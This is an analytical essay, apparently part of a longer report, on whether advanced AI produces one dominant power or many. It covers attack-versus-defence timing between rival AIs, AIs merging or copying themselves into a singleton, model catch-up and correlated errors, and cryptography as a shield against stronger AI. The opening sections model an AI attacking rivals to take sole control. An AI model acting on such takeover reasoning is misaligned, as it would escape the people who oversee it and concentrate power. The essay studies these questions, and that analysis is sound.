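Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, both philosophers, model the moment when one AI can attack and the next is still preparing its defence. The first AI ends up alone if

$$T_{\text{attack}} < T_{\text{lag}} + T_{\text{defence}},$$

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. The time each AI takes to develop cancels out, because the model assumes it is the same for both. If the lag is about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3, they put the chance of a single winner at 0.3%. With a lag of about 60 days and an attack that takes about 6, a single winner is almost certain.

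More rivals make a single winner less likely. If an attacker has a 90% chance of defeating each of ten rivals, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 35% chance of defeating them all. An AI that doesn't know whether it is first also has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

This model doesn't include the returns parameter, so a quick attack could produce a singleton even if returns diminish steeply, and a quick defence could preserve many powers even if they don't.

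The 1991 Gulf War shows how much a technological lead can matter. According to Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead crushed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, without a clear advantage in numbers. If AI made one side's military research ten times faster, that side could gain such a lead in two or three years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, the leading side would have to stop nearly every missile, and a rival that expected to lose its deterrent might strike first.

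Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. If larger economies grow faster in percentage terms, as they do when $r$ is above 1, the largest one's share of world output rises towards 100%. But countries that trade freely grow as one bloc, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, would fall behind the other countries if they traded freely among themselves. A bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest. In Forethought's equation, growth is proportional to the square of output, so if a bloc starts with 60% of world output, its output reaches infinity when the other bloc's has only tripled.

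Followers can also copy, which is much easier than inventing. For instance, American AIs might earn the most by directing workers in German factories, which would put the new machines in Germany. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the essay's forum copy thinks secrecy would become easier once AIs do the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team.

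A single company would have a harder time. Forethought imagines one with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals catch up. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month, but Forethought had estimated about one doubling a year just after human-level AI. It now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than it did then. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, said in Katja Grace's reading group that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, but that others would have time to respond if the change were slow.

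A leader can also use a temporary lead to take resources permanently. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought suggests that a country far ahead in technology could claim most of the rest. If returns diminished to nothing, its rivals could eventually learn everything it knows and still have far less energy to use.

### Copies, mergers and break-ups

Firms and empires stop growing partly because the people in them have their own interests. In Millidge's example, a pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province has to worry that the general will try to replace him. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millions of copies might then act as one, at a scale no human organisation could manage, even if each copy gained little from extra intelligence.

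Separate AIs might also merge by agreement. Bostrom describes a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can detect cheats, everyone else has a reason to join, and the followers could become a singleton without winning a war. Millidge suggests that AIs might combine into "super-minds" whose values reflect those of their members. He concedes that this may lead back to a singleton, and that a singleton may be permanent. If so, and if the chance of one forming is 1% each year, the chance that the world still has several powers after a century is only 37%.

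Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that minds and states hold together only against outside resistance, so any singleton would split into factions once it had no rivals left. This would preserve plurality however high the returns to intelligence were. The essay's main technical evidence is that researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute, spent two decades trying and failing to find a mathematical design for an agent that would provably keep its goals. But a ruler doesn't need a proof of its own stability, and Bostrom's singleton can contain agents with conflicting aims, as a democracy does. States do collapse, so the argument gives more reason to doubt that a singleton would last forever than that one could form.

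### Will cheap models catch up?

Diminishing returns might also spread power by letting cheap AI systems catch up with expensive ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training a model with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. (Thompson also led the study of computing power in chess, weather and other fields.) Each year, both developers' hardware becomes 1.4 times as cost-effective and their algorithms 2.8 times as efficient. Loss, the measure of prediction error, follows a scaling law with a floor:

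$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

The $1,000 initially buys about $10^{20}$ operations. Working through the equations gives these results:

| Years | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Cheap model's avoidable loss, compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | equal |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7 times |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 52 times |

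The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though by year 20 the leader is spending roughly the world's annual output on one model. The cheap model catches up because neither model can get below the floor. But the leader pulls further ahead in the last column, which gives the ratio of the two models' losses above the floor. The opposite happened with the two identical developers and $r = 0.5$, where the ratio shrank while the difference grew. Whether the models converge therefore depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters for the task.

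Gundlach and colleagues think loss differences track most important capabilities, but they name two exceptions. In a contest, tiny differences in skill can decide who wins. And an AI that learns from its own experience, instead of from a fixed body of human text, may acquire abilities that the scaling law doesn't cover. Both exceptions are serious for a question about power, because power is often a contest and reinforcement learning has already produced much of the recent progress. In their model, the $1,000 developer also gets every algorithmic advance as soon as the leader does, but a secretive leader would try to prevent that.

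Their data, which end in May 2025, are sparse and mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use, the best had nearly caught up with the best at any price on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. The first result is about access to good models, and the same company may own both the cheap model and the expensive one. If a billion people used excellent assistants from three companies, those companies would still decide how the assistants behaved.

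### The gaps in late 2026

In December 2026, the released models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all near the frontier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within about a day of each other, which suggests that their unreleased models were also close in ability, at least in mathematics. Outsiders cannot measure that gap properly because the companies withhold their strongest models for a time.

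The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, from December 2026, describes an American open-weight model. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the pace of research. At the current pace, the gap is small. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer four months behind needs about 1.8 times as much computation to match the leader. But suppose AI made research ten times faster and the follower got the same boost four months after the leader. When the follower got it, the leader would be 40 months ahead at the old pace, and the follower would need nearly 400 times as much computation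 to match it.

Computing capacity is much less evenly spread than model quality. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate covers two sites rather than the total capacity of two countries. If a developer had a lasting 14-fold advantage in computation, its $k$ would be about 5 times higher, assuming the exponent of 0.6 for duplicated research from the earlier example. With $r = 0.5$, its system would become about 24 times as capable as its rival's. Chinese developers have so far stayed much closer than that, so copied methods and their own innovations must have made up for much of the missing hardware.

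## Do hard problems reward many different solvers?

Variety often helps with hard problems. Even the most capable AI system overall might do badly on problems that suit another way of thinking, in which case many different minds would remain useful. But "many solvers" can mean varied methods, separate processes running at the same time, or independent agents with their own goals, and a system can have any of these without the others.

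| | Varied methods | Separate processes | Independent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program that chooses among several solvers | yes | no | no |
| 800 copies of one solver on a supercomputer | no | yes | no |
| 20 rival employers who screen applicants with the same AI model | no | yes | yes |
| 20 rival employers who rely on their own recruiters | yes | yes | yes |

Only independent goals make a world multipolar. A singleton could use thousands of methods on millions of machines.

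### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The most general argument for variety relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready extended to search problems in 1997. A search problem here is a function $f$ that assigns a value to every point in a finite set $X$. An algorithm picks a point, learns its value, uses the values so far to pick another, and never returns to a point. After $m$ steps, a scoring rule $c$ turns the sequence of values it has found, $Y(f,m,a)$ for algorithm $a$, into a score. For any two algorithms $a$ and $b$, any scoring rule and any score $k$,

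$$\#\{f : c(Y(f,m,a)) = k\} = \#\{f : c(Y(f,m,b)) = k\},$$

where $\#$ counts functions. Both algorithms get each score on equally many functions, so their averages over all possible functions are equal. An algorithm that looks for low values by moving downhill does no better, on this average, than one that moves uphill.

Averaged over all possible functions, search algorithms perform equally well because they all perform badly. Most possible functions have no pattern in their values, so the values an algorithm has already checked don't help predict the rest. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint) gives the average number of steps needed to find one of $n$ acceptable points as $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$, where $|X|$ is the total number of points. With $2^{100}$ points and one solution, that is about $2^{99}$ steps, the same as checking the points in a fixed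 order.

Under the theorem, variety has no advantage either. A program that switches among ten search methods is itself a search algorithm, so its average performance is the same as any other algorithm's.

Real problems also differ greatly from the average over all functions. Igel and Toussaint explain that the theorem holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. Few sets meet this condition. For functions that assign one of two values to each of four points, 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets qualify. Swapping two neighbouring stops on a long delivery route usually changes its length only a little, and randomly shuffling the lengths among routes would destroy that regularity. SAT solvers can also use the formula itself instead of only testing assignments, which gives them a further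 advantage.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. He argues that an algorithm succeeds when it suits the problems it is used on, and that showing the world isn't uniform doesn't establish which algorithm to use. How many different methods succeed therefore depends on how much structure the world's problems share.

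Hard problems may have a lot in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks still learned useful patterns, which the paper attributes to a general bias toward simple explanations. It also notes that a few kinds of neural network have replaced many specialised programs for vision and language.

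### When a second solver helps

Suppose two solvers each take either 1 second or 1,000 seconds on a problem, with equal chance, and nobody knows in advance which. One solver alone averages about 500 seconds. If the two take turns on one machine until either finishes, the average depends on how their times are related.

| Relation between the two solvers | Average time |
|---|---|
| One is always fast when the other is slow | at most 2 seconds |
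| Independent | about 500 seconds |
| Identical | about 1,000 seconds |

Independent solvers sharing one machine gain nothing here, because both are slow a quarter of the time, and the pair then needs about 2,000 seconds. On two machines, they would average about 250 seconds. The large gain comes from solvers that fail on different problems.

If the slow runs come from unlucky random choices, though, a single solver can do just as well. Its owner can stop it after one second and restart it with new random choices, and it will need two attempts on average.

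### Portfolios for SAT

An algorithm portfolio is a set of solvers with a rule for running some or all of them. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a portfolio that chooses a solver for each formula. It first runs one or two solvers briefly to solve the easy formulas. For the rest, it measures features such as the ratio of clauses to variables, predicts each solver's running time, and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. An early version won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. On a mixture of random, handmade and industrial formulas, it averaged 159 seconds, compared with 389 for the best single solver.

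In *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, the same group tested a newer version on formulas from the 2011 competition.

| Formulas | Best single solver | SATzilla | Perfect choice among the same solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 71.7% solved | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Handmade | 49.7% | 66.0% | 73.7% |
| Random | 60.3% | 80.8% | 82.0% |

SATzilla was trained on other formulas from the same competition, so its training covered the kinds of formulas it was tested on. It gained least on industrial formulas, where most solvers had similar designs and tended to be slow on the same inputs.

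The solvers that helped SATzilla most were often not the best overall. In the 2007 competition, a solver called TTS solved 39 formulas and Minisat solved 72, but TTS won the higher medal because it solved 12 that no other entrant could. This is the best evidence that a weaker mind can be useful to a stronger one, provided it succeeds where the stronger one fails and somebody knows when to use it.

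Many nearly identical solvers can also do very well if they communicate. Parallel SAT solvers can share the clauses they learn from contradictions, so that none repeats a search that another has already ruled out. Dominik Schreiber and Peter Sanders found, using a system called MallobSat, that sharing clauses works even if all the copies start out identical, because messages arrive at slightly different times and the searches diverge. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere later improved MallobSat, in *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design*, by removing most of the differences between its copies. When copies simplified the formula in different ways, about 22% of them could use less than half of the clauses they received.

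The simpler version won the parallel track of the 2025 competition by about 3%, according to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025). SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the next year's best single-processor solver solved 276 formulas, with 5,000 seconds for each. A version of MallobSat solved 300 on 32 processor cores with 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with 200 seconds each. The 800-core run solved only one more formula than the 32-core run and used five times as much total processor time, but its time limit was one-fifth as long.

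### Can diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a result that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their simulation, 2,000 points on a ring have random values between 0 and 100. A solver has three different step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. It tries each in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three leads to one. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.5, while groups of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

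Hong and Page also proved that if the pool of solvers and the group drawn from it are both large enough, a random group is almost certain to beat a group of the same size made up of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that all the solvers agree on how good each solution is, that none ever moves to a worse one, and that for every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can find an improvement.

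The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial. In a large enough pool, the group of best performers consists of copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same place. At every point, someone in the random group can help, because the theorem assumes such people exist. Thompson concluded that the theorem does not support claims about diverse groups of people, and thought the simulation mainly showed the benefits of randomness.

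The simulation also makes ability almost useless, because the values on the ring are random and unrelated to one another, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. A solver's success on one ring is little evidence that it will do well on the next. In 2019 Patrick Grim and colleagues made the values change more smoothly from point to point. Skill then carried over between problems, and groups of the best solvers often beat random groups.

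### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A world with many AI systems benefits from their variety only if the systems fail on different problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

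Similar errors greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. If $N$ answers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that were estimating quantities, and 0.91 between repeated answers from one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

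| Source of the answers | Correlation | What 30 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 30 |
| Human forecasters | 0.2 (middle of the range) | 4.4 |
| Different small models, estimating | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Three leading models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on different questions. Also, when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently.

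These numbers give some support to the idea that people will remain useful, though the benefit of a different perspective shrinks as the gap in ability grows. Suppose a person's errors are unrelated to a model's, and estimates are combined using the best weights. If the person's typical error is less than about twice the model's, adding the person's estimate improves accuracy more than adding a second, equally good model whose errors have a correlation of 0.59 with the first model's. If the person's typical error is ten times the model's, adding their estimate reduces the squared error by only 1%.

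In two studies, voting among models did not beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting did not always select the right answer. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for programs written by 12 models. Voting gained less than half of what it would have if the models had failed independently, and no combination beat the best model.

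Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no system that chooses among their answers could score above about 95%. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. On an easier mixture of tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice among the 15 would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained several programs to make that choice from the text of the question, but none was reliably better than always using the best model. SATzilla could choose well because features of a formula help to predict which solver will be fast, whereas the wording of a question apparently helps little in predicting which leading model will get it right.

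Still, the models are not all alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models' errors on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best. In the forecasting study, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, so similarity on one kind of task is a poor guide to similarity on another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended questions. Groups of five models chosen for variety gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability, a useful gain but much smaller than SATzilla's.

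Having many owners does not guarantee much variety either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked an AI model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, giving each applicant 20 separate chances, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Some of the agreement is reasonable, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere.

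### One AI agent or several?

Copies of the same model can also divide up a job. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on its internal test of research tasks. The group of agents used several times as many tokens, so much of the gain may have come from extra computation.

Later that year Yubin Kim and researchers at Google and MIT compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving teams and single agents the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a question at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Agents that had to keep one another informed had fewer tokens left for the plan itself.

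In web searches, agents that communicated directly did 9.2% better than a single agent, and those with a central coordinator did only 0.2% better. Whether one agent, a hierarchy or a network does best therefore depends on the task. But the experimenters set every agent's goals, so even the agents in networks had no independent interests.

### Distance and local knowledge

Some decisions have to be made near the events they concern. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth by optical fibre, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second can complete 100 million in that time. A signal to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed there in 2021, the descent took seven minutes and a signal took more than eleven, so the rover had to steer itself.

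In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason for making decisions locally. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which customer can wait, and it is scattered among people who could never report all of it to a central planner. Prices let these people coordinate anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why.

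Central planning also takes a great deal of computation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in 2012 that the work of planning an economy by linear programming grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. A plan with 1,000 times as many variables would take about 30 billion times as much work. Solving 1,000 separate plans of the original size would take only 1,000 times as much, but would leave out the trade between them.

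These are good arguments for having many decision-makers, but weaker arguments for having many independent goals. The Perseverance rover made its own landing decisions while still serving NASA's goals. A singleton could likewise place a copy of itself in every factory and let the copies trade at internal prices. It might even avoid the problem of factory managers hiding spare capacity to get easier targets, because copies that shared the planner's goals would have no reason to hide it.

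Distance is a more serious obstacle between stars. Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply would take more than eight years. Copies that kept learning in the meantime might develop different goals, and the original would find out too late to correct them easily. In Millidge's example, an AI stays in constant contact with the copy it sends to conquer a province, which would not be possible over such distances.

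### Intelligence with many dimensions

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of WIRED, describes intelligence as a combination of many abilities rather than a ladder with animals below people and AI above them. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thinks every design involves trade-offs, so a general mind cannot match specialists at everything, and he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He expects a growing variety of minds instead of a single superhuman one.

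Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of the first claim. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. Any single score depends on how someone divides and weights the tasks, and equally reasonable choices can give very different results. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, and warn against judging the whole system by either.

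A single number hides a lot about an agent's abilities, but an agent that is better than its rivals at every task comes first however anyone weights the tasks. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two agents would win all of 20 tasks would be about one in 500,000. In practice, language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is why a single capability index can summarise their scores.

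Kelly's claim about trade-offs has mixed support. The specialised SAT solvers that Green and colleagues tested beat the best general ones on average, as Kelly would expect. But a general AI agent had written them cheaply, so a general system can gain specialised abilities by building tools. An agent also doesn't have to be best at everything to hold power. People decide whether to cut down a forest, for example, even though squirrels are better at remembering where the acorns are.

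### One owner, many methods

The main objection to the whole argument is that a single owner can run a varied portfolio. SATzilla ran other people's solvers, and its users did not need to give the solvers' authors a say in the decisions.

Xu and colleagues kept SATzilla, a portfolio of existing solvers, out of the main SAT Competition in 2011 so as not to discourage people from developing new ones. By 2026, SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* barred pure portfolios of solvers by different groups from every track except the one for large-scale cloud computing. The solvers' variety was valuable, but that did not protect their developers from a program that combined them, so the organisers used a rule to protect them.

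Independent developers had some bargaining power in 2011 because SATzilla could only combine methods that people had already invented. AI may reduce that power. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites SAT solvers and tests the results. In the researchers' own tests, its best solvers outperformed the top two entrants in the 2025 competition. If one owner can generate new methods this way, that owner has less need for outsiders who think differently.

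However, an owner may not be able to generate every useful kind of variety. Its systems may share blind spots from the same training data, as the correlated errors suggest. It might also punish or ignore systems that report unwelcome facts, while a rival would have a strong incentive to publicise them. These are reasons for a sensible ruler to want independent critics. But a ruler can value criticism without giving up control, and one that cares more about control can accept some extra mistakes to keep it.

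## Can hard problems protect weaker minds from stronger ones?

Reading an encrypted message without the key requires solving a hard problem, and the people who encrypt it choose how large that problem is. Even a much stronger reader may then be unable to solve it. Adams suggests that anyone serious about restraining AI should likewise build the obstacles out of hard problems. Hard problems can also help a weaker party that has to rely on a stronger one, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

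### Keys and guesses

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of random bits that the sender and the recipient share. With the key, unscrambling takes a fraction of a second. Without it, and without a flaw in the cipher to exploit, an attacker has to try one key after another. There are $2^{128}$ possible 128-bit keys. At $10^{18}$ guesses a second, trying them all takes

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}} \approx 3.4\times10^{20}\text{ seconds} \approx 10^{13}\text{ years},$$

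or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. (On average the right key turns up halfway through.)

Each extra bit of key length doubles an attacker's exhaustive search and adds very little work for the defender. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles a message in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes about 40% more work to use but multiplies the search by $2^{128}$. An attacker who gets 1,000 times more computers can search keys about ten bits longer, but the defender can add those ten bits first.

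### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

A proof that P differs from NP would show only that NP-complete problems have some hard cases. A defender who picks keys at random needs almost every key to be hard to find. The defender also has to create each problem together with its answer. Physicists have a similar difficulty when they hide a solution in a random 3-SAT formula, because the way they hide it can leave clues.

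What the defender needs is a one-way function, a function $f$ that is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. If $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, then for every efficient algorithm $A$ the probability

$$\Pr\bigl[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\bigr]$$

must eventually fall below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. Multiplying two large primes may be such a function, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

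In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo, who later helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, described five worlds we might live in. He illustrated them with the story of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who embarrassed his teacher by instantly adding up the numbers from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's version, the teacher wants revenge and looks for a problem that his much cleverer pupil cannot solve.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
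|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, with fast algorithms | Nothing, since Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist but are hard to find | Spend about as long finding a problem as Gauss spends solving it |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but there are no one-way functions | Defeat Gauss, but without being able to show the class the answer |
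| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Defeat Gauss and then show the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also share the answer with another pupil, aloud, while Gauss listens |

Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets over a line that anyone can listen to. Web browsers and messaging apps depend on it. In Minicrypt, weaker parties could still encrypt messages if they had met beforehand to share a short key, and they could create signatures that nobody could forge.

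Strangers in Minicrypt might have a little protection too. In a method Ralph Merkle proposed in 1974, one person publishes a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a key and a serial number. The other person solves one at random and announces its serial number, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper has to solve about half a million puzzles to find the same one. But an eavesdropper with a million times more computation can do that about as quickly as the two strangers agreed on the key. Protection against an attacker that much stronger requires a gap between the defender's work and the attacker's that grows much faster than it does in Merkle's method.

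One method works in all five worlds. If two people share a random key as long as everything they will ever write to each other, and never reuse any of it, the scrambled text contains no information about the message except its length. Unlimited intelligence would not help an eavesdropper. But the two people have to deliver and guard an enormous key, so hardly anyone uses the method.

In Algorithmica, weaker minds would lose most of their secrets, but they would gain a fast method for finding short mathematical proofs, good designs and anything else they can efficiently check. A computer could then do much of what now takes exceptional intelligence.

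### What AI found in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and used a mathematical symmetry that nobody had noticed. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key from HAWK-256, a small challenge version, takes three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took 60 hours to find a weakness that halved HAWK's key strength, and that each discovery cost about $100,000.

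The other attack was on a version of AES with only seven of its ten rounds. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, which is equivalent to shortening the key by about eight to ten bits. It also requires the defender to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. Neither attack affected a system in use.

A result from November was more worrying in theory. Cryptographers have been replacing older public-key methods with new ones that use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The main new standard for exchanging keys, ML-KEM, uses lattices with a repeating structure, which keeps the keys short. Anthropic's models found an algorithm for quantum computers that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time as

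$$n^{O(\log n)},$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

ML-KEM uses $n = 256$. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm to base 2, the attack would take $256^8$, or $2^{64}$, steps, which would be alarming. But CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still too many to carry out.

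If somebody did get the constant down to 1, defenders would have to lengthen their keys much more for the same gain in security. Raising the attacker's work from $2^{128}$ to $2^{256}$ steps would require increasing $n$ from about 2,500 to 65,536, whereas against an exhaustive search it only requires doubling the key length. Defenders could instead use lattices without the repeating structure, on which Anthropic found no better attack, or add more blocks, which is how ML-KEM already reaches its higher security levels.

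In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use these standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change is a greater risk than the attack.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and the new post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM, are not affected. Neither company is publishing its methods, so outsiders cannot tell how many resources an attack would require. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He advises readers to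 assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older kinds of public-key cryptography.

Adams wrote that serious people are mostly not worried about strong AI making cryptography obsolete. That still looks right for ciphers such as AES, but it is much harder to defend for public-key cryptography, where most of the year's important discoveries were made. Public-key methods need more mathematical structure than ciphers do, which a clever attacker can try to exploit. If AI systems kept breaking public-key methods but not ciphers, weaker parties would in practice live in Minicrypt.

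Defenders also work much more slowly than the model that attacked HAWK in 60 hours. American and British authorities aim to finish replacing vulnerable encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that many organisations do not know which algorithms they use, and some will have to replace physical equipment. A weaker party can therefore lose even if a secure replacement exists, because it cannot install it in time.

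### Quantum computers and the refutation of ETH

Quantum computers threaten the same older methods. In 1994 Peter Shor described a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time, which would break RSA, and a related one that would break elliptic-curve cryptography. Longer keys would hardly help. With textbook arithmetic, doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies the work of both running Shor's algorithm and decrypting with the key by about eight.

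The standard attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about $2^{128}$ operations on an ordinary computer (ecdlp.live, *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*). A quantum attack would take far fewer, but nobody has built a large enough quantum computer. Researchers keep reducing the size required. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) examines a design that uses 893 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, for the central step of an attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve. These qubits are error-corrected, and building each one would take many physical qubits.

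Ciphers are much safer. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search algorithm would reduce a search through $2^{128}$ keys to about $2^{64}$ steps. A quantum computer performing a billion of these steps a second would still need nearly 600 years, and 100 such computers would be only about ten times faster than one. A 256-bit key brings the number of steps back to $2^{128}$.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has also led to new theoretical attacks. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, published a subexponential algorithm for breaking elliptic curves on ordinary computers, according to the Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo). *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a paper written mostly by ChatGPT, applies the same technique to structured lattices. It rules out any practical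 use, because the technique starts to help only at astronomical sizes, far beyond a 256-bit key. The published refutation therefore does not endanger deployed systems. It is not public whether the undisclosed weaknesses are related to the refutation.

Encryption may also protect a secret for only a limited time. In an advisory of 2 December, which Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. A message sent today has to stay secure for as long as its contents matter, even against attackers much more capable than any today.

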